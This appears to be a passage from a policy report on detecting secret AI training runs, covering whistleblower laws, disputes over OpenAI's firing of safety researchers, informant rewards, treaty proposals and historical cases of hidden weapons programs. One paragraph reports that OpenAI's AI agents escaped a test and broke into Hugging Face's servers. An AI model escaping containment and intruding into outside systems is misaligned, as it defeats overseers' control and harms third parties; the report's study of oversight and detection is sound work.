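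New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so the state's older, general labor law is more useful to insiders. That law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. Sayidali and colleagues note that this makes New York unusual.

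The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would use the same test of a substantial and specific danger, and extend it to national security. Congress has long used the danger test to protect government employees, and courts have not required a catastrophe to happen before someone may speak. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. According to Capitol Releases, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with back pay and damages.

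In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time including contractors, who build data centers and often run them. The defense bill was still before Congress in early December. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

Even the federal bill might not protect someone who reports a run only because it is large. The company's lawyers could argue that using 10²⁶ operations is not dangerous in itself, and an engineer who had never seen the finished model might struggle to answer. A legal duty to declare large runs would solve much of this problem. The engineer would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the company had left a run undeclared, and would not have to show that the run was dangerous. General laws that protect people who report illegal acts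 would then cover many more people. For detecting secret training, such a duty might therefore help insiders more than another whistleblower law.

China's government encourages some kinds of reporting. In 2019 its cabinet called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks, and rules from 2021 let market regulators pay up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for a tip. An engineer at a private company might use these channels to report fraud or an unsafe product. But China has no public rule requiring developers to declare training runs above a certain size, and reports go to the state, which may have ordered the run.

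If an insider in China tells a foreign body about secret training, this could count as passing on state secrets or intelligence, for which Chinese law allows life imprisonment and, in the gravest cases, death. Since 2022 the Ministry of State Security has also offered rewards for tips about threats to national security, including more than 100,000 yuan for the most important tips. A colleague could therefore earn money by reporting the insider.

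### Three disputes at OpenAI

The best-known conflicts over what AI insiders may say have been at OpenAI. They show what can happen to employees who speak to outsiders, though none concerned a secret training run.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. After Vox reported on its exit agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US securities regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to government rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

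In June 2024, between these two events, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing employees' promises not to criticize the company, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. The letter did not give employees any legal rights.

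The third dispute began around October 1, 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That summer OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to investigate and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

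OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publicly describe the conduct.

The researchers gave their accounts in a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. The letter said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for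 putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

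The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to forbid disappearing messages about confidential work. But an employee who wanted to warn an outsider about a secret run might well use Signal with disappearing messages, and a dishonest company could then use the same rule to dismiss them.

The researchers' letter said that communications about the firings had left current employees "afraid to speak," but nobody has published a survey of the staff. OpenAI denied abandoning its commitment to outside safety monitoring and said in October that it was finalizing contracts with independent assessors. Some insiders at other companies were already speaking publicly. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September with a warning about the race to build more powerful AI, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported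 that the city council's speaker had urged other AI whistleblowers to testify. But Coxon went public before the dismissals, so his case can't show whether they discouraged anyone from speaking.

### Paying for information

Money can make up for some of what an informant loses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, as Scher notes, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

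The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays informants 15–30% of the money it collects in large cases, usually those with more than $2 million in dispute. Since 2007 it has paid informants over $1 billion and collected more than $6 billion with their help. One informant, the banker Bradley Birkenfeld, exposed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans hide money. He went to prison for his part in the scheme, then received $104 million in 2012. An insider in a secret AI project might likewise have the best evidence and share some of the blame.

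These programs would rarely pay for a tip about secret training. The SEC could do so only if the company had also broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about what it spent. The reward also depends on the fine, which may be too small. For an informant who receives a fifth of the fine and has a one in ten chance of being paid,

expected reward = 0.1 × 0.2 × fine.

To match Kokotajlo's $2 million, the fine would have to be $100 million. SB 53 allows a maximum of $1 million per violation, so even a guaranteed 30% share would bring only $300,000. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A reward of a tenth of that would persuade many people to report, but the EU does not pay rewards for reports under the AI Act.

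Payment is also slow. Large IRS awards commonly take about a decade, because the agency must first win the case and collect the money. The prospect of a reward may still deter a company from starting a secret run, since managers can't know which employees will be tempted to report it. If an agreement depended on early warnings, it could pay part of the reward as soon as an inspection confirmed the tip.

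Rewards fit chip smuggling better because many warehouse workers, freight agents and resellers see chips in transit without working for an AI company or owning its shares. In 2025 the American senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, under which the government would pay informants 10–30% of the fines it collected for export violations. These rewards could be large, since civil penalties can reach twice the value of the goods. According to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in two months. The maximum fine for that would be $1.02 billion, and the reward from such a fine would be at least $102 million.

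The government would have to collect the fine first, though, and smugglers often work through companies with few assets. A fixed payment for each recovered chip would avoid this problem. At a tenth of the H100's release price, the payment would be $3,400 per chip, or $34 million for a hidden site with 10,000 chips. But some people might buy chips, hide them and have a friend report them, so the program would have to check who had owned them.

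### What a treaty could add

An international agreement could make secret training runs illegal wherever it applied and give informants someone outside their country to tell. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes whistleblowers as one of several ways to locate chips and verify restrictions on research. It would be overseen by an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so an American reporting an American project would be using a system that the accused government helps run. The recipient of the report would need enough independence to keep it from that government until inspectors were ready.

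Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels, rewards modeled on the SEC's whistleblower awards, and asylum that could extend to the informant's family. Asylum helps only people who can leave, and it matters that relatives are included because a government can punish those who stay behind.

Inspectors could also approach employees. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and Scher suggests similar interviews with AI researchers. If inspectors routinely interview everyone in a department, a person who tells them something does not stand out. He adds that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That could protect researchers from pressure by inspectors, but they could not safely use the interview to report their own country, so a treaty would need some other safeguard.

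Clark and Sohn's plan and Rotblat's clause would oblige citizens to report. One of Scher's two ideas that could make such a duty more concrete is for leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a secret project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. His precedent is from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Their answers filled a file of nearly 700 pages, which suggests that some people will report past wrongdoing when the head of their organization asks. The case is weaker evidence that people would report if a leader issued the order only for show.

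He also proposes that organizations regularly submit signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is active or planned. If each of the five knew of a violation and had an independent 10% chance of refusing to sign, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A violator would try to choose five people who knew nothing, so inspectors should choose the signers and include people who schedule work on the chips.

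A treaty would also need a way to act on reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site at short notice, and the host country can't refuse, but only a member state can request one. No member state ever has. Under the same rules, an informant would have to persuade a government to take up the case and accept the diplomatic consequences. Letting the inspectorate open a case itself would remove that obstacle, though governments would be less likely to agree to it.

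### False tips, trade secrets and spies

Rewards and anonymity could attract worthless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An office can handle bulk submissions like these quite easily. A believable lie from a competitor that wants inspectors inside a rival's data center is more dangerous. Paying only for confirmed tips removes the profit from inventing one, but a competitor might not care about the reward. The EU directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, which would deter a named employee more than an anonymous one. Keeping accusations confidential during the first checks would limit the damage from false reports that people still filed.

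Companies also reasonably fear that informants will give away valuable secrets. A treaty could limit this risk by protecting first reports that contain only the site, the number and type of chips, and the dates. These are enough to estimate a training run's size without revealing code, data or the model itself. The treaty could require any further evidence to stay on the premises for inspectors to examine.

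Governments will worry most about espionage. A foreign intelligence agency could use the reporting channel to find unhappy engineers, then offer them money for much more than evidence of a violation. Limiting what informants may send and forbidding inspectors to contact them about anything else would reduce this risk, but neither rule would stop an agency willing to cheat. Intelligence agencies already try to recruit AI engineers, so the channel would add to an existing danger. The added risk is easier to justify for an agreement that bans training than for one that only requires companies to declare it. In either case, member states would have to change their secrecy laws so that a protected report was not a crime, and a government planning to cheat would have the strongest reason to refuse.

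## How secret weapons programs were found or missed

Nobody has yet had to search for an AI project that secretly broke a treaty. But governments have hidden weapons programs from inspectors, rivals and allies since the 1940s, and historians now know how outsiders learned of many of them.

Most of these programs were nuclear. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which countries now usually make with thousands of centrifuges. Biological weapons need little more than the equipment of a vaccine factory, so their production is easier to disguise.

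The table lists ten projects that eventually became known. Governments or the public count as knowing about a project once they had strong evidence of it. Delays are measured from the start of the program, or from the start of construction for single sites. Several dates are approximate.

| Project | Size | Began | Other governments knew | Public knew | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
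| Israel's Dimona reactor | One reactor, with a hidden plutonium plant | 1958 | 1960 (2 years) | 1960 (2 years); size of arsenal in 1986 (28 years) | A businessman's remark; later a technician |
| Soviet biological weapons | 60,000–70,000 staff | 1973 | 1989 (16 years) | 1992 (19 years) | Defectors |
| South Africa's bombs | About 1,000 staff in all | 1974 | 1977 (3 years) | 1993 (19 years) | A Soviet satellite; later the president |
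| Iraq's biological weapons | 25 missile warheads, about 160 bombs | 1974 | 1995 (21 years) | 1995 (21 years) | Import records and a defector |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Several thousand staff | 1982 | 1991 (9 years) | 1991 (9 years) | A defector and postwar inspections |
| Iran's Natanz plant | Space for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2000 | By 2002 (2 years) | 2002 (2 years) | An opposition group, then satellite analysts |
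| Syria's al-Kibar reactor | One reactor | 2001 | 2007 (6 years) | 2007 (6 years) | Photographs from inside, then an air strike |
| North Korea's Kangson site | One large hall | 2002 | Reportedly by 2010 (8 years) | 2018 (16 years) | Leaked intelligence and satellite images |
| North Korea's Yongbyon centrifuge hall | 2,000 centrifuges | 2009 | Unclear | 2010 (1–2 years) | North Korea showed it to visitors |
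| China's missile silos | 320 silos | 2020 | By 2021 (1 year) | 2021 (1 year) | Satellite analysts |

The median delay was six years for governments and seven or eight for the public.

### Insiders who talked

Newspapers had reported the existence of Dimona in 1960, but Mordechai Vanunu revealed what Israel was making there. He worked for almost ten years as a technician in Machon 2, a plutonium plant beneath a little-used building. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), published in the *Sunday Times*, reported that he smuggled in a camera and took more than 60 photographs. Nuclear scientists who examined his evidence for the newspaper calculated that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times earlier estimates.

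*Israel's nuclear ambiguity* notes that Vanunu's claims were not entirely new, but now came from an identifiable source. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison for the disclosure.

The Soviet biological program was far larger and stayed hidden longer. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then set up a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat, to develop and produce them. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, plus perhaps 15,000 at military facilities. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site.

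Western governments got one strong hint of the Soviet weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A Russian émigré magazine reported an explosion there that November, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They refused to let independent scientists investigate, and 13 years passed before President Yeltsin admitted the truth, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Residents noticed that something was wrong but could not prove the cause.

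Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. His account showed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) partly explains the long silence. The program was more secret than the nuclear one, few people knew more than their own part, and the KGB told staff that the United States was doing the same work. Davis also blames Western governments, which had closed intelligence desks and reassigned their experts because they no longer took biological weapons seriously.

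Pasechnik's defection did not stop the program or inform the public. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, but Kremlin documents show that Soviet leaders decided to keep lying (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). Western experts visited four sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, defected in 1992. He later told the US Congress that the program had still been running during the visits and that the Soviets had covered up what they could (Alibek, 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). The Spectator (1993) was the first British publication to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he arrived.

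### What these cases say about leak rates

The earlier estimates of exposure depended on a guess at how likely each insider is to talk, and two of these programs allow a rough check of that guess. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites Alibek's figure of about 9,000 scientists and engineers at Biopreparat. The first known defector came after about 15 years, so there was one leak in at most 135,000 person-years. If staffing averaged half its peak, each person's yearly chance of leaking was about 1 in 70,000. The earlier guess for a state program, 1 in 100,000, therefore looks reasonable for a closed society.

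At Dimona, only about 150 people could enter Machon 2, and one of them spoke after roughly 20 years, a rate of one leak per 3,000 person-years. At that rate, a 293-day training run that 300 people understood would have about an 8% chance of exposure. At the Soviet rate, the chance would be 0.2–0.3%.

Both rates come from programs that somebody exposed, so they may be too high. In South Africa's secret weapons program, by contrast, no insider is known to have told the public before President de Klerk announced in 1993 that the country had dismantled the six bombs it built in the 1980s. The program employed no more than 300 people at a time, about as many as worked on GPT-4. Over ten years, that is at most 3,000 person-years, so their silence would not be surprising even if each person had a 1 in 3,000 chance of talking every year.

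### A defector and a fabricator

Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. United Nations inspectors had already noticed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July, Iraq had admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

When Kamel fled, Iraqi officials assumed he would reveal everything. Before he had told inspectors much, the officials admitted to the weapons and led inspectors to a farm with hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, which they blamed Kamel for hiding. A violator may therefore confess because an insider has left, even if the insider has little proof. This worked in Iraq partly because inspectors were already in the country and sanctions gave the government a reason to cooperate.

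Another Iraqi informant did great harm by making false claims. Rafid al-Janabi, a chemical engineer whom intelligence agencies called Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports from him, but American intelligence officers could not question him directly until 2004. By then Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented al-Janabi's claims to the UN Security Council, and the United States had invaded Iraq. The laboratories did not exist, and al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made them up.

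### Pictures without an explanation

American aircraft photographed Dimona during construction in the late 1950s, according to the National Academies' 2005 study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. But the US government understood what Israel was building only after people began to talk about it. In the summer of 1960, an employee of an American company told diplomats in Tel Aviv that an Israeli oil executive had mentioned a French-built reactor near Beersheba. Cohen and Burr call this the earliest known reference to Dimona in American records in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015).

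The United States had missed other clues. In 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat about plans for an experimental reactor, but intelligence analysts assumed he meant a small one that an American company was supplying. In 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, which some reactors need, but the memorandum never reached senior officials. Even after the businessman's tip, an Israeli official on a helicopter tour told the American ambassador that the site was a textile plant, an answer he had made up on the spot.

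Iran's nuclear site at Natanz became public in a similar order. On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, announced that Iran had a secret nuclear site there, which the group said was for making reactor fuel. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research organization in Washington, used commercial satellite images to argue that the site was probably a centrifuge plant.

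The opposition group revealed the site's location, and the satellite analysts identified its purpose. But American intelligence had reportedly been watching the site and had discussed it with international inspectors before the group's announcement. The group may also have received its information from a foreign intelligence service, though nobody has proved that. The publicity still put pressure on Iran to let inspectors in, and they visited Natanz in February 2003.

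Kangson, near Pyongyang, took much longer. American officials had reportedly identified it as a suspected enrichment site by 2010, but the public learned its location only in 2018, when journalists and satellite analysts followed up leaked intelligence. Analysts then argued for years about whether the hall held centrifuges or was a workshop for making their parts. In 2024 North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, said the photographs were consistent with the building at Kangson. Satellites had shown the hall clearly all along, but they could not show the machines inside, just as they cannot show what an AI chip is computing.

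The discovery of China's missile silos is the best case for open-source work. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a previously unknown missile training area by matching features in a Chinese state television video to satellite images. China had covered the silos under construction there with inflatable domes, like those over tennis courts in winter. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that he and other researchers then looked for the same domes elsewhere. Within a month they found three more fields with room for 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia has in operation.

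The domes protected the silos from the weather and hid their details, but they also made the sites easy to recognize. A violator who built several AI data centers to one design could make them easy to recognize too. The silos had no obvious civilian equivalent, though. US Strategic Command also quickly confirmed the find, saying the public had discovered what the command had been warning about.

### Sites that almost everyone missed

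Iraq enriched uranium in the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear sites. The inspectors checked that declared material was still there, and Iraq did its secret work in other buildings, some in the same complex. It used an electromagnetic method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, so few analysts were looking for it. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, a defector described the program. Inspectors then photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

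The discovery led governments to give the IAEA broader inspection rights. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that detection has usually improved in bursts after crises, as it did here. If AI follows the same pattern, the first inspectorate will be weak, and someone may have to cheat successfully before governments strengthen it.

Syria hid a reactor at al-Kibar inside a boxlike building with no visible cooling towers. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was until Israel obtained photographs from inside. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, and open-source analysts identified the site only the following month. Infrared satellites could not have detected heat from the reactor because it had not started, just as they could not detect heat from an AI data center that is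 still empty.

Satellites had monitored North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site for decades when, in November 2010, officials there showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a new hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. They said construction began in April 2009, the month they expelled the inspectors. The hall was inside an existing building, so satellite images could show work on the roof but not the change of purpose. This case is the closest nuclear parallel to an undeclared training run in a known data center.

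Open-source analysts can also overestimate a weapons program. A Georgetown University team that studied China's military tunnels in 2011 produced the estimate of up to 3,000 Chinese warheads that NTI cites as a warning. The figure was more than ten times the usual estimate at the time, and critics traced it partly to old internet posts. A year earlier, Kristensen and his colleague Robert Norris had estimated the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads, just before the government announced that it had 5,113. Analysts can check their work on the American stockpile against budgets and treaty data that the United States publishes, while the Georgetown team had inferred the tunnels' contents from their length.

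### Was the record good or bad?

The National Academies conclude that American intelligence learned of every known foreign nuclear weapons program well before the country had a working bomb. Cohen and Burr call the late discovery of Israel's Dimona reactor a severe intelligence failure. Both are right, because they use different standards. When the United States discovered Dimona in 1960, it expected Israel to produce its first weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, or possibly as early as 1962. But Israel had made its deal with France about three years earlier, and Cohen and Burr argue that exposing the project a year or two sooner might have allowed American pressure to end it.

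Outsiders can also know that a site exists without knowing what it can do. In December 1960, one American report correctly stated that Dimona would include a plant to extract plutonium for weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024) point out in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* that all known later reports treated the question as unsettled until the late 1960s. American scientists visited roughly once a year during most of that time, but Israel kept them out of the key areas.

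The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War intelligence estimates with what countries were really doing. In Good Authority, he writes that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time. That figure may overstate the agencies' skill if many of the estimates were easy ones about countries with no program. Most errors were underestimates. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, so the overestimate of Iraq in 2003 was a rare exception.

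Three of his other findings matter for AI. Agencies did worse on large, complex programs, especially those that also produced nuclear power, so a large civilian industry seems to help hide secret work. They also did worse on countries that imported much of their equipment, which surprised him because supply chains should be easy to follow. Chip tracking may therefore be less reliable in practice than in theory. But he found that stricter inspections of civilian sites led to better estimates of secret work.

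Inspectors have in turn depended on intelligence agencies. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA learns of many suspect sites from tips by national governments. The older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, but all the programs it missed either came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. The strongest systems in wide use have had no known major failures, but they have faced only a few known attempts to cheat. If there were three attempts, a system with only a 37% chance of detecting each one would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

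### The programs nobody found

The table cannot include programs that nobody discovered. Suppose countries start 100 secret programs. Fifty are careless, with a 20% chance of discovery each year, and fifty are careful, with a 1% chance. After 20 years, outsiders will have found about 49 careless programs and nine careful ones. A historian who studied those 58 would conclude that most secret programs are careless, although 41 careful ones were still hidden.

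The dates in the table can mislead in the same way. Outsiders found both projects that began after 2005 within two years, whereas several older ones took more than a decade. Korda notes that commercial satellite images have improved, from showing details of about one meter in 2010 to 25 centimeters now. But a project that began in 2020 and stays hidden for 15 years will not enter a table like this until 2035.

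There are some reasons to think few nuclear programs remain unknown. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that states want nuclear weapons largely to deter others, which works only if others know about the weapons. Of the ten countries that have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. New leaders also sometimes reveal programs that their predecessors hid.

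These reasons apply less well to AI. A government could use a secret model for hacking or weapons research without telling anyone, and a company could use one to improve its products. The Soviet biological program is the better comparison, because the government never planned to announce it and it stayed secret until insiders defected.

### Bomb factories and AI clusters

The National Academies estimated what a plant would need to make about ten bombs' worth of material a year. The table compares such plants with AI clusters, using the earlier H100 figures, which exclude cooling.

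| | Plutonium reactor | Centrifuge plant | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | About 80 kg of plutonium a year | About 250 kg of enriched uranium a year | 10²⁶ FLOP in 293 days | 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days |
| Heat or power | 250 MW | 0.3 MW | 10–13 MW | 130 MW |
| Building | Large, with special features | About 10,000 square meters, ordinary outside | About 2,000 square meters, unusually heavy cooling | Large halls, many cooling units |
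| Distinctive residue | Radioactive material in used fuel | Traces of enriched uranium | None | None |
| Civilian look-alikes | Power and research reactors | Many industrial buildings | Hundreds of data centers, some factories | Other large data centers |

A large AI cluster gives off heat on the scale of a plutonium reactor, and the National Academies consider such a reactor practically impossible to hide. Even the 10,000-chip cluster draws more than 30 times as much power as the centrifuge plant. By size alone, a frontier training site should be easier to find than the enrichment plants that governments took years to discover. But a cluster of about 200 H100s would draw no more power than the centrifuge plant.

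The size of AI projects will become less useful for detecting them. Making a given amount of plutonium will always release about the same amount of heat in a reactor, but Scher and Thiergart report that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If algorithms also continue to reduce the computing needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, a project that takes 130 MW today would need less than 10 MW in under two years.

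AI sites are also less distinctive. When a plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect more than 100 kilometers away. Inspectors who wipe a wall with filter paper can find particles that show whether someone enriched uranium there, even after the machines are gone. From the graphite in an old reactor, they can estimate its lifetime plutonium production to within about 2%. A training run leaves no comparable physical trace in a building. Once the owner has erased the logs and moved the model, an inspector would find ordinary chips that could have been used for other work.

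Secret AI facilities are also harder to distinguish from civilian ones than secret nuclear facilities are. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW, which is within the range Koopmanschap and Barten give. An unexplained data center is usually an ordinary one, whereas an unexplained reactor is suspicious in itself because governments must declare reactors in most countries.

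Counting works in a similar way for both, and has similar limits. South Africa gave inspectors its records, its sites and its staff, and they could still account for its enriched uranium only to within about 5%. The National Academies correct a common misunderstanding about such margins, which is that a cheat can safely hide as much as the margin of error. If inspectors' estimate is unbiased, with a 95% margin of U, and they raise an alarm only when a declaration falls below that range, then

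chance that a hidden stock of size h escapes notice = Φ(1.96 × (1 − h/U))

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. Hiding as many chips as the full margin works only half the time, while hiding a fifth as many works 94% of the time. With 20 million chips and a 5% margin, a violator could therefore be fairly confident of hiding 200,000 chips, but not a million. If those 200,000 chips were H100s, they could still complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months.

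The most important difference is that secret AI training could finish much sooner than a weapons program. Israel began building Dimona in 1958 and did not come close to having a weapon until the late 1960s, so the United States could discover the site two years late and still have years to act. A developer might need less than two years to build a site with 100,000 H100s. If governments took two years to discover it, as at Dimona, training could already have begun. If they took six years, the median in the table, the site could have completed about fifty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP by then. A run of that size in a known data center needs no construction and takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s, while the shortest detection delay in the table is about a year.

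## What a report proves and what silence is worth

The United States had years to check its first clues about Dimona, but a secret training run may finish only a few weeks after someone hears about it. Investigators therefore need to test the story quickly.

### Testing a tip

Suppose an anonymous engineer tells a reporter that a former factory has held 10,000 H100s since March and is being used to train a forbidden model. The reporter can check much of this from a desk. That many chips need at least 13 MW, so satellite images from before and after March should show new cooling equipment. A company register may show who bought the factory, permits may list its generators, and trade data may include a large shipment of servers. If the images show no new equipment, the tip is probably wrong, unless the owner has worked hard to hide the heat. If everything fits, the reporter has learned only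 that the building is probably a data center, which may be legal.

| Claim in the tip | What outsiders can check | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The building holds thousands of chips | Cooling, power supply, generators, shipments | A count inside the building |
| A certain company runs it | Company registers, contracts, former staff | Leases and accounts |
| The chips have been training one model for months | Very little | Job records, code, the model itself |
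| Nobody declared the run | A public register, if there is one | The inspectorate's own files |

If the tip concerns an undeclared run in a known data center, the building and its owner are already public knowledge, so images and permits add nothing. The reporter needs documents or a second witness instead.

A second witness helps only if they learned of the run separately. Two engineers who both heard about it from the same colleague count as one source, just as Curveball's hundred or so reports did. A utility technician and a researcher on the model would know different things, so if they agreed on the dates and the amount of power, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. But each new person the reporter contacts might warn the owner, who could then erase the logs.

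Together, reporters, satellite analysts and researchers who search trade records could do all of this within days or weeks, but they could not force anyone to let them inside. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, member states would supply most of the intelligence, and the treaty body could follow up with challenge inspections.

Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could respond to suspicious but inconclusive evidence. They could first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If that failed, they could interview more employees and check more chips at the suspect site, then ask to read the developer's code. In an extreme case, they could demand that the owner switch off the chips during the investigation. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, as Baker and colleagues assume, pausing 100,000 chips for a week would cost about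 $34 million, so inspectors could not demand a pause for every rumor.

### One real site and a hundred false alarms

Most buildings flagged as possible secret training sites will be false alarms, even if the test is good. Suppose investigators screen 10,000 buildings, one of which is a secret training site, with a test that wrongly flags 1% of the others. They will get about 100 false alarms. Even if the test always catches the real site, a flagged building has only about a 1% chance of being it.

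A tip about a particular building improves those odds. The rule for combining evidence is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

In this example, a match is 100 times as likely at a real site as at an innocent building. If one tip in ten is true, the odds that a reported site is real are 1 to 9 before anyone checks the image. A match raises the odds to 100 to 9, or a 92% probability, so an image that meant almost nothing in a mass search is strong evidence after a tip.

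This assumes that false tips name buildings at random. Someone who invents a tip can pick a real data center, which will pass physical tests whether or not it is doing anything forbidden. Honest tips can mislead in the same way, because a neighbor who suspects secret training has usually noticed an ordinary data center. If the 10,000 buildings include ten legal data centers and the secret one, physical tests can narrow the search to those eleven but not much further, which leaves each with a 9% chance of being the secret site. To identify it, investigators need evidence about what the chips are doing or whether the owner declared them.

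### Planted stories and forged evidence

Competitors and rival governments might plant false stories, and a violator could also send false reports about its own project. If it leaked the project's true location with an absurd story attached, investigators might dismiss both.

AI now makes it easy to forge supporting evidence for a report, such as photographs of server halls, purchase orders and months of plausible messages between colleagues. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will become more important, partly because AI may also make electronic communications less secure.

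That seems right for anonymous documents. An investigator who meets an informant can confirm where the person works and ask questions that only an employee could answer. But people can lie in person too, and an informant in a closed country may be unable to meet anyone.

A flood of forged tips can protect a violator without convincing anybody, as Rotblat feared hoaxes would. Suppose an office can investigate 100 tips a year. If it receives 100, it will investigate the true one. If it receives 1,000 that look equally good, the true one has a 10% chance of being investigated. AI can help sort the tips, but forgers can also use it to make theirs look better.

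Investigators are safer relying on evidence that the informant could not have altered. They can buy satellite images from the company that took them and get corporate records directly from the registry. A forged purchase order for 10,000 chips is unlikely to fool them if the building has no way to power that many. These checks also help a truthful informant, because a guilty company can now dismiss any authentic document as an AI forgery.

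### The military city outside Beijing

Outsiders cannot settle some claims even with good images. China is building a military complex of about 1,500 acres (six square kilometers) some 20 miles southwest of Beijing. Military experts expect it to replace the army's command center in the Western Hills, according to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*.

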